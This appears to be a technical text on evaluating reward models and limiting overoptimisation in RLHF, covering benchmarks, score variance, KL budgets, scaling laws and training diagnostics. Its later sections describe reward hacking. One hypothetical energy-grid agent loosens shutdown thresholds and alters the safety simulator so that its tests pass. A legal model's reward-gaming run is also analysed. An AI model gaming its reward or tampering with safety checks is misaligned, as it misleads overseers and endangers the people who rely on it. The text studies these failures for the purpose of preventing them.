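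Calibration measures whether the size of the score gaps matches how often people choose the higher-scoring answer. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 0.85 predicts that they will choose it 70 per cent of the time. To check this, the designer groups pairs with similar gaps and counts people's choices. If people chose the higher-scoring answer only 60 per cent of the time in the 0.85 group, the gap should have been about 0.41. If the gaps in every group are about twice as large as they should be, halving all the scores roughly corrects them without changing the accuracy. Good calibration alone isn't enough, because a model that gives every answer the same score predicts 50 per cent for every pair, which is perfectly calibrated if the pairs are in random order but doesn't rank the answers.

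The designer can also edit one detail of an answer and score it again. Changing a correct dose from 5 to 50 millilitres should lower the score, while changing "doctor" to "physician" should hardly affect it. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword every answer in their test without changing its meaning. The accuracy of six reward models changed by at most 2.1 percentage points. That is reassuring, but accuracy can stay stable even if some verdicts change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, so it also helps to count the changed verdicts.

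### RewardBench 2

A benchmark lets designers compare reward models on the same questions. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, the most widely used benchmark. About 70 per cent of its 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased questions that people typed to a chatbot. In five of its six areas, the reward model has to give its highest score to the one correct answer out of four, so random guessing would score 25 per cent.

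| Area | Prompts | What makes an answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models agree that it is accurate |
| Precise instructions | 160 | It obeys a rule that a program can check, such as avoiding the letter u |
| Maths | 183 | It matches the majority result, which the researchers then checked by hand |
| Safety | 450 | It refuses or complies as a written rubric requires |
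| Focus | 495 | It answers the question asked, not a slightly different one |
| Ties | 102 | It is one of several correct answers, such as any colour of the rainbow |

Ties partly tests calibration. A reward model should score right answers such as "red" and "green" above every wrong answer, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than any gap among the right ones. Otherwise, training might teach the policy to always answer "red".

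Reward models score about 20 points lower on average on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. The best overall score Malik and colleagues report is 84.1, from the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model. That model scores 98.4 in the focus category but 66.3 in the precise instruction-following category.

More recent scores are hard to compare with these because the papers changed the test. *R-Align* (2026) reports 87.9 for a judge built on Qwen3-14B, but it tests the judge on pairs of answers. If a judge's errors on the three pairs from each four-answer question were independent, getting 87.9 per cent of pairs right would mean getting only about 68 per cent of questions right. *RM-OPD* (2026) also splits the questions into pairs and keeps only maths and safety, while *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out Ties. These scores therefore don't establish whether newer models have passed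 84.1 on the original test.

### From benchmark scores to better policies

Best-of-n sampling tests a reward model on a particular policy without training the policy. The policy writes n answers to each prompt, the reward model picks one, and people or a program check whether the picks are better than the policy's ordinary answers. Malik and colleagues did this with 113 reward models and 16 answers per prompt, using seven existing tests of skills such as maths, coding and factual knowledge. Scores on the RewardBench 2 benchmark correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the picks, so a high score is good evidence that a reward model will select well.

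The benchmark scores predicted training results much less well. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same policy, an early version of the open model Tulu 3 that averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training. The weakest reward models gave worse results, but among those that suited the policy, all with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 raised its average to about 60.

Malik and colleagues found that some of the highest-scoring reward models, which they had built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, hardly improved the policy, Tulu 3. The two models share a base model but were trained further in different ways. Results also fell sharply when the reward model and the policy were trained on different prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise designers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model instead of downloading the finished one. They tested only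 one policy, so the size of this effect for other policies is uncertain.

Ma and colleagues claim that their benchmark, which tests whether reward models can recognise what an individual user wants, predicts training results better than earlier personalised benchmarks. For each of its 2,830 pairs, a language model wrote one answer to meet the user's personal criteria and another to avoid them. The best judge reached 75.9 per cent accuracy in its best subject area. Part of the shortfall is due to missing information, because the main test didn't give reward models the user's history, but simply adding the history made them worse. People also rated the preferred answers somewhat more helpful, at about 4.9 out of 5 compared with 4.4, so the answers differ in more than personal fit.

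The evidence that the benchmark predicts training results comes from only six reward models. Their accuracy ranking correlated at 0.26 with their ranking in best-of-16 sampling and at 0.37 with their ranking after training. The least accurate of the six came second in both. Leaving out that model would raise the correlations to 0.70 and 0.90, so the sample is far too small to support a firm conclusion. The narrow error margins that Ma and colleagues report for each model's accuracy don't make up for having so few models.

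Benchmarks can still reveal a serious fault. *Agent-RewardBench* (Men, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could recognise the better next step for an agent using websites or acting in a virtual home. On the safety questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose correctly only 22 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. That model dates from 2024, and the researchers deliberately kept difficult pairs. But a score well below chance means that the model usually prefers the wrong step, and training an agent on its choices would reinforce those mistakes.

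### An accurate reward model that teaches slowly

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while training also depends on the gaps between them. Suppose a policy writes four answers equally often, and two reward models score them as follows:

| | True value | Flat model | Spread model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 1.0 | 0.53 | 0.9 |
| Answer B | 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.2 |
| Answer C | 0.4 | 0.49 | 0.5 |
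| Answer D | 0 | 0.47 | 0.4 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Variance of the scores | | 0.0005 | 0.065 |

Policy gradient methods, the usual way to train a language model on a reward, push each answer up or down in proportion to its probability and to the difference between its score and the average score. Both reward models have an average score of 0.5. A simplified training step multiplies each answer's probability by exp(score − 0.5) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

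The flat model raises the probability of A from 25 to 25.8 per cent and the policy's average true value from 0.500 to 0.508. The spread model raises the probability of A to 36.1 per cent and the average true value to 0.565. Although the spread model ranks a third of the pairs wrongly, it improves the average true value about eight times as much.

Multiplying the flat model's scores by ten would make it the better model to train on here, so a fair comparison requires a common scale, which Razin and colleagues use. A model that is still flat after rescaling probably uses most of its score range on answers that the policy rarely writes.

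"What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?" proves a lower bound on the time a policy needs to improve by a given amount. The bound is inversely proportional to the cube root of the variance in the rewards given to the policy's outputs, so it rises tenfold if the variance falls by a factor of 1,000. In a simplified setting, the paper also proves that training can take arbitrarily long with a perfectly accurate reward model, but can be fast with one that ranks almost every pair of outputs wrongly if it scores a single good output much higher than the rest.

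The best reward model therefore depends on the policy. If a policy wrote only B and C, training on the spread model would quickly shift it toward C, the worse answer, while training on the flat model would slowly shift it toward B. Razin and colleagues prove a similar result using two reward models that each give a high score to a different good answer and the same low score to everything else. If a policy almost never writes one model's high-scoring answer, it gets nearly equal scores from that model and learns almost nothing.

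Best-of-n sampling can't reveal this problem because it uses only the order of the scores. The flat model in the example would still pick the best response every time. This may partly explain why RewardBench 2 predicts best-of-n results better than training results.

### Training experiments on variance

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on a policy with 2.8 billion parameters. They used ArmoRM, a strong existing reward model, as the true objective, or "gold reward model." They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from the public dataset. They made a sixth by squeezing ArmoRM's scores together while keeping their order, so it was perfectly accurate but its scores differed little between answers.

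| | Only the policy's answers | Half and half | Only the dataset's answers | Perfect order, squeezed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance on the policy's answers | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| Accuracy on the policy's answers | 66% | 64% | 59% | 100% |
| Accuracy on the dataset's answers | 63% | 76% | 76% | 100% |

Training on the squeezed model raised the gold reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models did. After one pass through the training prompts, the rise in gold reward correlated at 0.83 with variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. A combination of variance and accuracy predicted the rise best, with a correlation of 0.94. One of the six reward models was built to be accurate but to raise the gold reward slowly, so the negative correlation doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful.

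At first, training on a learned reward model even worked better than training on the gold reward itself. That advantage disappeared with longer training, when the gold reward levelled off sooner under the learned models and could fall.

In another experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several policies with four public reward models, and the best reward model varied from one policy to another. Training with the highest-variance reward model increased that model's scores the most, but the gold reward didn't rise to match because the model was inaccurate. A designer therefore needs to check both accuracy and variance. The designer can measure variance by sampling several answers to each training prompt from the policy and scoring them with the reward model. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) describes related methods that choose training prompts this way, since the policy learns nothing from a prompt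 whose answers all get the same score.

### Errors that do no harm

Accuracy also counts every mistake equally, although some have no effect on training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that a wrong score for an answer usually matters little if the policy almost never writes that answer, or if the score is too low to move the policy toward that answer and it isn't the best one.

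Some of a reward model's mistakes help training. Suppose a policy writes a mediocre answer with a true reward of 0.6 on 40 per cent of attempts and the best answer, with a reward of 1, on 2 per cent. Its other answers earn 0, so the average reward is 0.26. With correct scores, the push towards the mediocre answer is 0.4 × (0.6 − 0.26) = 0.136, and the push towards the best is 0.02 × (1 − 0.26) = 0.015. Shang and colleagues prove that training can get stuck near mediocre answers for an arbitrarily long time. A reward model that wrongly gave the mediocre answer a low score would avoid this. For the same reason, partial credit can slow learning if the policy produces partly correct answers much more often than fully correct ones.

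Shang and colleagues used this theory to design versions of accuracy that account for how much each ranking error would harm training. These usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy did across several families of language models, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

A short training run is therefore hard to replace. *R-Align* compared two judges with similar benchmark accuracy by training the same 8-billion-parameter policy with each. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving on separate tests of general knowledge, science, code and instruction following, while the other's average score collapsed. The training reward did not reveal this difference, so the policy's answers need a judge other than the reward model. People should do at least some of the judging, since another AI judge may share the reward model's mistakes. A run that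 is too short can still mislead, because it favours reward models that improve the policy quickly and may end before the policy starts exploiting a flaw in the reward model.

### Comparing rewards in control tasks

For robots and games, researchers can also compare two reward functions directly, but subtracting one from the other would count differences that don't change which policy is best. For example, the original and shaped rewards for the robot looking for its charger differ on almost every move but lead to the same best policy.

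In 2021, Adam Gleave and colleagues proposed a distance that ignores such differences. They adjust the reward for each move by adding the average reward of moves out of the new state, discounted by one step, and subtracting the average reward of moves out of the old state. In the charger example, shaping added 4.5 to the reward for moving into the doorway and subtracted 5 from the reward for every move out of it. Discounting the 5 by one step gives 4.5, so the two effects cancel. They then measure the correlation between the two adjusted rewards, which also removes differences of scale.

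Measuring how far a learned reward is from the true reward requires no policy training, but *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) points out that it requires knowing the true reward. Such distances are useful in simulations where researchers know the true reward, but not to a designer who is trying to find it.

Muslimani and colleagues use a person's ranking of trajectories instead. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient compares it with the ranking by return:

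coefficient = (P − Q) / √( (P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y) )

This is Kendall's τ with an adjustment for ties. P is the number of pairs ordered the same way in both rankings, Q is the number ordered oppositely, X is the number tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking.

Suppose a reward gives a safe drive 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. If a risky drive ends safely 90 per cent of the time and crashes otherwise, its expected return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. Most people would rather stay parked. The two rankings agree on the other five pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. The designer can also see from the disagreement that the crash penalty is too small.

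Shaping doesn't change the coefficient as long as the trajectories in each pair start from the same state, or from the same distribution of states. When the starting states differ, shaping can reverse the order of the returns. In the charger example, the return is 10 from the doorway and 9 from the hallway under the original reward, but 5 and 9 under the shaped reward.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 people with reinforcement learning experience. The task was a small grid world in which an agent must find food but can't eat while thirsty. Participants saw an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories and repeatedly chose between two reward functions. They picked the one that trained better agents in 65 per cent of choices without the coefficient, 93 per cent with it, and 95 per cent when they also saw a chart of the two rankings. They also reported a lower workload when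 they had the coefficient.

The "expert" was a program that ranked trajectories by the true measure of success, so the ranking contained no human errors. Participants could also succeed just by choosing the reward with the higher coefficient. The study therefore shows that the coefficient identified better rewards in this task, but it did not test how well the coefficient works with a human expert's ranking or how much it helps someone write a reward from scratch. In this grid world, 12 varied trajectories gave nearly the same coefficients as 1,200, though a complicated task may need more. Like accuracy, the coefficient uses only the order of the returns, so a reward with a perfect coefficient can still be too flat for an agent to learn from quickly.

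## How far to optimise against a learned reward

A reward model can pass every test in the previous section and still produce a bad policy, because training the policy changes the answers the reward model has to score. The designer therefore has to decide how hard to optimise. With best-of-n sampling, this means choosing n. With reinforcement learning, it means choosing how long to train and how far the policy may move from the reference policy.

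### Two definitions of reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if increasing its expected return can never decrease the expected true return. A proxy can fail this condition even when it ranks every answer correctly. Suppose a language model can give three answers to a prompt:

| | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
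| Answer A | 1 | 1 |
| Answer B | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Answer C | 0 | 0 |

A policy that always writes B has a true reward of 0.6 and a proxy reward of 0.4. One that chooses between A and C by coin toss scores 0.5 on both. Switching from B to the coin toss raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward, so the proxy is hackable.

Skalse and colleagues prove that almost every proxy can be hacked, meaning that some change in the policy raises the proxy return but lowers the true return. If the policy can choose actions at random with any probabilities, a proxy that ranks policies differently from the true reward is unhackable only if one of the two rewards is constant. This is because a policy's return is an average of rewards, weighted by how often the policy reaches each outcome. Unless the gaps between rewards have the same proportions in both reward functions, some small change in the weights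 raises one average and lowers the other.

Skalse and colleagues prove, however, that every finite set of policies has some non-trivial unhackable proxy. For example, if the language model had to give the same answer every time, it would have only three policies, and the proxy in the table would be unhackable. The theorem is little help in practice, because training can change a neural network's probabilities by tiny amounts in almost any direction.

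If a definition counts nearly every proxy as hackable, a designer can't use it to identify the usable ones. *Correlated Proxies* therefore compares the trained policy against a base policy, such as typical human driving in the traffic simulation. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour, and it is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that this is less strict than the 2022 definition. The proxy in the table is not hackable under this definition, because the policy that maximises it always writes A, which is also the best answer.

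Overoptimisation can occur without reward hacking in this second sense. Suppose a policy's true reward starts at 0.5, peaks at 0.8 and ends at 0.6 while the proxy reward keeps rising. The final policy is still better than the initial one, but stopping at the peak would have produced a better policy.

### How KL divergence measures optimisation

The KL divergence from the reference policy measures how selective a policy has become. A policy that writes only the best 1 in 1,000 of the reference policy's answers has a divergence of log 1,000, or 6.9. To limit the divergence, a designer can stop training early or subtract λ times the divergence from the reward, as in the objective behind direct preference optimisation. At λ = 0.1, the penalty for a divergence of 6.9 is 0.69, so moving that far improves the objective only if the policy's reward rises by more than 0.69.

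For best-of-n sampling, we can calculate the divergence without training anything. Give each answer a percentile u between 0 and 1 according to its score from the reward model. The reference policy is equally likely to produce any percentile, while the best of n answers has the probability density n · uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average logarithm of this density, which is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. For the best of n answers, log u averages −1/n, so

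KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This assumes that no two answers have the same score. The table also gives the average gain in quality, in standard deviations, if quality follows a normal distribution and the reward model is perfect:

| Answers sampled | KL divergence | Gain with a perfect reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 3.85 |

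Going from 1,000 to 10,000 samples adds only 0.61 to the gain, even with a perfect reward model.

### The 2022 experiment on overoptimisation

Measuring true quality at every stage of training would take a huge number of human judgements. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a fixed gold reward model in place of people. The gold model labelled the comparisons used to train proxy reward models, then scored the policies optimised against those proxies. The paper's models are now old, but researchers still use this design.

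For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

gain = d · (α − β log d), where d = √KL

The constants α and β depend on the size of the proxy and the amount of data it learned from. Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.5. The gain is 1 at a KL divergence of 1 and peaks at 1.36 at a divergence of 7.4, although the peak isn't visible in the proxy's own score. The gain then falls to 0.98 at a divergence of 25 and to zero at about 55.

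At the same KL divergence, reinforcement learning made less progress than best-of-n sampling and also overoptimised less. A designer therefore can't apply a safe KL limit from one method to the other. The relationship between proxy and gold scores was similar for both methods.

Larger policies started with better answers and gained less from training. Their gold scores peaked at about the same divergence as those of smaller policies, with about the same gap between proxy and gold scores. In the traffic simulation, by contrast, the larger networks exploited the proxy sooner.

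Direct preference optimisation has no separate reward model, but it can still overoptimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score and found that the same curve fitted this family of methods well, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length changed the trade-off between divergence and quality but didn't stop overoptimisation, and may have made it worse.

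### How much the comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons but found no clear law for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simplified model. They imagine a large collection of possible answers whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The designer has M comparisons, and the policy may diverge by K from a reference policy that chooses without any knowledge of the rewards. They prove that

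gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

The proof limits the gain in two ways, one of which uses the divergence. The reference policy chooses its answer independently of the rewards, so the reward of that answer follows a normal distribution. A standard inequality from information theory then shows that the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t. This limit is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

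The other limit comes from the data. M comparisons cover at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The data provide no information about the rest, so choosing one of them gains nothing on average. At best, the policy picks the answer with the highest reward among the 2pM relevant ones, and the highest of N normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean. The extra 1 in the formula accounts for the option of choosing an average answer instead.

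With σ = 1 and p = 0.01, the formula gives:

| Comparisons | Divergence at which the bound stops rising | Highest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 6.4 | 3.58 |
| 300,000 | 8.7 | 4.17 |
| 3,000,000 | 11.0 | 4.69 |

Ten times as much data raises the ceiling by 12 per cent, from 4.17 to 4.69. Doubling the ceiling from 4.17 would take about 65 quadrillion comparisons.

A designer shouldn't treat 8.7 as a safe budget, because the formula bounds what the best possible policy could gain, and a real policy may peak much earlier. The formula also predicts a plateau, but a policy that keeps exploiting its reward model's errors can get worse.

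Aouad and colleagues prove that a suitable set of comparisons can achieve gains of the same order. Their construction uses M comparisons to compare every pair among about √(2M) answers. With 300,000 comparisons, that covers 774 answers, of which about eight are relevant to a given prompt. The best of eight averages 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, far below the ceiling of 4.17. The construction's gain comes close to the ceiling only when both the data and the divergence budget are very large.

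### Testing the law with a larger gold model

Aouad and colleagues then repeated the gold-model experiment with current models. Their gold model, a reward model with 70 billion parameters, labelled 300 pairs of answers to each of 1,000 prompts. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. For each proxy, they drew up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling reached at any n. They also reweighted the same answers to approximate the result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

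The theory predicts that this peak rises as √(log M). For the smallest proxy with error-free labels, that form explained 99.2 per cent of the variation, compared with 80.3 per cent for √M and 57.1 per cent for M. When about a third of the labels contradicted the gold model's ranking, the √(log M) form still explained between 94.7 and 96.3 per cent.

The experiment is good evidence that returns diminish sharply as the data grows, but weaker evidence for a square-root curve. A curve based on log M explained 99.0 per cent for the smallest proxy, and fitted slightly better than the square root when that proxy had noisy labels. The two forms are hard to tell apart over this range, and statistical tests favoured the square root only for the two larger proxies with error-free labels.

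The researchers also fitted the height and slope of each curve freely, so the experiment doesn't test the figure of 8.7. The theory treats an answer outside the comparisons as completely unknown, but every test answer was new to the proxy. p only roughly represents how reward models generalise between prompts.

Using a gold model also leaves several problems untested. An answer that fools the gold model counts as an improvement. The gold model and the proxy are both language models, so they may share weaknesses that people don't have, such as overrating confident or well-formatted answers. The experiments also leave out the errors that occur when human raters get tired, disagree with each other or see only part of what happened. Overoptimisation against real people's preferences could therefore begin earlier than in these experiments. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences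 and with actual policy training to future work.

### Why errors grow with selection

A reward model's score is the true quality of an answer plus an error, so choosing the highest score also favours answers with a large positive error. Suppose quality and error are independent and normally distributed with the same spread. On average, half of the winning answer's lead over the average score then comes from quality and half from error. The highest-scoring of 100 answers is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean in quality, compared with 2.51 if the answer were chosen by true quality. Errors of this kind reduce the gain in quality, but the gain still grows with the number of answers.

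Rare, large errors can reverse it. Suppose a reward model is perfect except that one answer in 1,000 is of average quality but contains a phrase that raises its score to 10, far above any other answer. This reward model is about 99.9 per cent accurate on random pairs of answers.

| Answers sampled | KL divergence | Chance that at least one has the phrase | Average score | Average true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
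| 10 | 1.40 | 1% | 1.6 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 10% | 3.2 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 63% | 7.5 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | Almost 100% | 10.0 | 0.00 |

Every row uses the same reward model. Its score rises throughout, but the true gain peaks and then disappears as the search becomes thorough enough to find the phrase almost every time.

A KL penalty gives little protection against heavy-tailed errors in the reward model, meaning that extreme errors are rare but much more common than a normal distribution would predict. Suppose the reference policy writes a certain bad answer once in a million attempts, and the reward model scores it 10,000 points too high. A policy that writes this answer 1 per cent of the time raises its average score by 100 points, but its KL divergence is only 0.08. The penalty grows only with the logarithm of how much more likely the answer has become, however large the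 error in its score. Capping the scores at 10 would cut the gain from 100 points to about 0.1.

Errors can also grow because the policy writes answers unlike the ones people compared. Suppose longer answers are better up to 200 words and worse beyond that, but every answer in the training data has fewer than 200 words. The reward model learns that longer is better, which is true within the data, and the policy learns to write 400 words. More comparisons of answers under 200 words won't correct this.

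Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, analyse this as a distribution shift. A reward model can rarely represent people's preferences exactly, so fitting it means choosing where it should be accurate. Ordinary training makes it as accurate as possible on the reference policy's answers, but a different fit would be better for the answers the policy writes later. Ackermann and colleagues show that the policy may never reach the best result, even with unlimited comparisons and training.

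The point at which further optimisation starts to do harm is hard to predict. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that designers can't locate it beforehand, and that general-purpose AI therefore needs a fixed limit on optimisation. They cite mathematical results in which the true objective falls without bound as the proxy rises, and consider this outcome plausible by default because milder outcomes require special conditions. They don't estimate where a particular system would fail. Designers may be able to detect a gradual decline during training and go back to an earlier version, so the case for a limit set in advance is stronger when people can't see the harm or can't undo it.

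### The argument that strong optimisation leads to catastrophe

Most known cases of reward hacking did little damage. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider a far more capable agent whose reward depends only on outcomes. Their example is a coding agent that manages an energy grid and earns reward for few outages and for passing simulated safety tests. It reduces outages by loosening the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, and passes the tests by changing the simulator, which creates a serious risk of a blackout. The designer could forbid both tricks once they were known, but there are too many possible ones to list in advance.

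Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between the performance levels of two agents that know nothing about what people want. One is a robot that acts at random, so it falls over and does no further harm. The other is a superintelligent robot that maximises a random reward. It rearranges the world to suit that reward, probably with disastrous results.

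They prove a minimum for how much information the learned reward must contain about the true one to keep the agent above the threshold:

information ≥ D / p

Here p is the average chance that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried. D measures how far the threshold lies above the level that maximising a random reward would reach. Dividing by p accounts for the need to identify more than one safe outcome, because any single outcome may turn out to be impossible.

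Suppose the threshold is 0.5 on a scale where a random reward would achieve about 0.001, so D is about 4 bits. If even the most attainable outcome is possible only once in a billion environments, the reward needs at least 4 billion bits. Each comparison provides at most 1 bit because it has two possible answers, so the designer would need at least 4 billion comparisons.

The theorem depends on strong assumptions. The designer fixes the reward before the agent learns about its environment, and the agent then finds the best policy for that reward. The true reward is also independent of which outcomes are attainable. Most importantly, the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is terrible reveals nothing about a nearly identical one. Real reward models, however, are useful because they generalise between similar cases.

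Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that share the same reward, and argue that generalisation is unlikely to solve the problem. Their argument assumes that if one outcome in a group is impossible, so are the others. That may be false for large groups. If a group contains 1,000 outcomes and each has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of being possible, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one is possible, and the requirement becomes much smaller. The information can also come from sources other than comparisons, such as the text on which a language model trains, which contains a great deal of information about what people want.

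Limited optimisation is more promising in this theory. Marklund and colleagues prove that even a reward with very little information can produce a policy better than the uninformed one, if the designer limits optimisation by the right amount. The proof shows that a suitable reward and limit exist but gives no method for finding them. The theory doesn't cover rewards that people keep correcting while the agent acts, or the usual practice of deploying a model unchanged after training.

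### What the remedies achieve

The simplest remedy is to stop training earlier. A KL penalty is an alternative, but Gao and colleagues found that, at a given divergence, it raised the proxy score without measurably improving the gold score. In their experiments, the penalty mainly affected how far the policy moved. Its strength still matters, because the best gold score improved when Ackermann and colleagues tuned the penalty. Both early stopping and a penalty work well only if something other than the reward model shows where the gold score peaks.

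Another remedy is to train several reward models and trust a score only when they agree. Suppose three models give an ordinary good answer scores of 3, 3 and 3, and a strange answer scores of 9, 2 and 1. The strange answer has the higher average, but the ordinary one wins if the designer ranks answers by their lowest score. Lowering the reward when it is uncertain, as this does, is called pessimism. Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which ensembles or pessimism reduced overoptimisation. They also cite a 2023 theoretical result by Banghua Zhu and colleagues, in which a policy trained on the best-fitting reward can fail while one trained on a pessimistic reward succeeds, provided the data covers the relevant behaviour.

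Ensembles don't help when all the models make the same mistake, such as overrating long answers because they learned from the same annotators. In a study that Aouad and colleagues cite, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. Pessimism has the same drawback as the cautious planning that kept a robot away from lava. It steers the policy away from unfamiliar answers, even when they are better.

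New comparisons of the policy's current answers directly address the distribution shift and provide the independent check that early stopping needs. The Pong agents that learned only from early comparisons suggest how much new comparisons can matter. However, people have to judge a new batch each time the policy has changed substantially.

Synthetic labels are cheaper but less reliable. Ackermann and colleagues tested a method that collects answers from the current policy, labels them automatically and retrains the reward model on them. For a 1-billion-parameter policy trained this way to summarise posts, the gold model scored the policy's summary above a reference summary 57.1 per cent of the time, compared with 62.9 per cent for ordinary reinforcement learning. Automatic labels on new answers may repeat the old reward model's mistakes.

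Ackermann and colleagues' method needs no new labels or answers. After a period of training, it refits the reward model to the original comparisons but gives more weight to pairs that the policy has become more likely to write. If the policy has become three times as likely to write one answer and twice as likely to write the other, their comparison gets a weight of 6. The policy then trains on the new reward model, with the KL penalty measured from the policy at the start of this stage instead of the original policy.

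This raised the win rate on the summarising task from 62.9 to 73.6 per cent, averaged over three runs. The method also beat ordinary reinforcement learning when both used larger policies, and on a chatbot task, though those results come from single runs. When a small version of GPT-4.1 provided the labels and judged the result, the win rate rose from 57.0 to 70.4 per cent.

Much of the gain may come from the change to the KL penalty. In a separate set of single runs, Ackermann and colleagues added parts of the method one at a time:

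| Training method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 59.6% |
| Restarting parts of the training algorithm | 60.0% |
| Measuring the KL penalty from a recent policy | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Moving the KL reference accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points. The weights were also nearly equal. True weights vary enormously between long answers, so the researchers raised them to the power of 0.001, which turns a weight of a million into about 1.01. Reweighting also can't supply information that the original comparisons lack. If none of them included a 400-word answer, no choice of weights will show that such an answer is too long.

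Limiting chi-squared divergence instead of KL divergence can give better protection against heavy-tailed errors. Chi-squared divergence is the average, under the reference policy, of the squared ratio of new to old probabilities, minus 1. For the policy that writes the one-in-a-million answer 1 per cent of the time, it is about 100, while the KL divergence is 0.08. The average error can't rise by more than the standard deviation of the errors under the reference policy times the square root of the chi-squared divergence. Limiting this divergence therefore limits the rise in average error whenever that standard deviation is finite.

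The protection from a chi-squared penalty also restricts useful changes, because the penalty discourages making rare answers more likely, whether they are good or bad. Best-of-1,000 sampling has a KL divergence of 5.9 but a chi-squared divergence of about 499, even if the reward model is perfect. The mathematical case for the chi-squared penalty is clear, but Gao and colleagues, Aouad and colleagues and Ackermann and colleagues all used KL divergence, so their experiments don't show how it would perform.

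A designer who can use only one remedy should probably collect regular human comparisons of the current policy's answers. The other remedies depend on the information already in the data and take little extra effort to add.

### Signs to watch during training

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no legal questions with a deliberately bad reward that counted citations, legal jargon and words but ignored whether the answer was right. The reward was written rather than learned, but they tracked correctness throughout, so the run shows which warning signs would have helped.

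The proxy reward rose from about −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. Accuracy fell from 50 to 7.2 per cent, mainly because the share of properly formatted answers fell from 90 per cent before training to 10.9 per cent afterwards. The reward capped each feature's contribution, but it still rewarded using more words than the 256-token limit allowed. Average length rose from 136 tokens near the start to about 250 in the second half of training, so the final line with the answer often didn't fit. Sahoo and Shenk can't yet say whether the model also learned to avoid committing itself.

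Two of their diagnostic signals compare the proxy reward with the true reward. One is the correlation between the two over recent answers, which should be high if the reward is sound. It stayed near zero for most of the run, so it was a sign that the reward had been uninformative from the start. The other, the regret gap, is

regret gap = rise in proxy reward − α · rise in true reward

where α converts true reward into proxy reward, based on how the two moved together in the first tenth of training. The gap had grown to about 1.1 by the end. This signal assumes that the two rewards are related early on. If they aren't, α is close to zero and the gap only shows that the proxy reward has risen.

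Both signals need some measure of true reward. For most learned rewards, this means having people or an independent judge score a small sample at regular intervals. The following signs are worth tracking, and several of them cost almost nothing:

- The reward model's score rises while the independent score stays flat or falls. This is the most direct sign of overoptimisation.
- The reward model becomes less accurate on new pairs from the current policy. In a small demonstration by Ackermann and colleagues, this accuracy fell quickly as the policy changed, and the true reward got worse after an initial improvement.
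- Answers become longer, reach the length limit or start to share the same layout or phrases. A count of missing final answers would have revealed the legal model's failure without any judgement of correctness.
- Several reward models disagree more about current answers than they did about earlier ones.
- The highest-scoring answers look strange to a person who reads them. Rare, large errors collect at the top of the ranking, so a random sample can miss them.
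- The KL divergence passes the point at which quality peaked in earlier runs with the same method and a similar amount of data.

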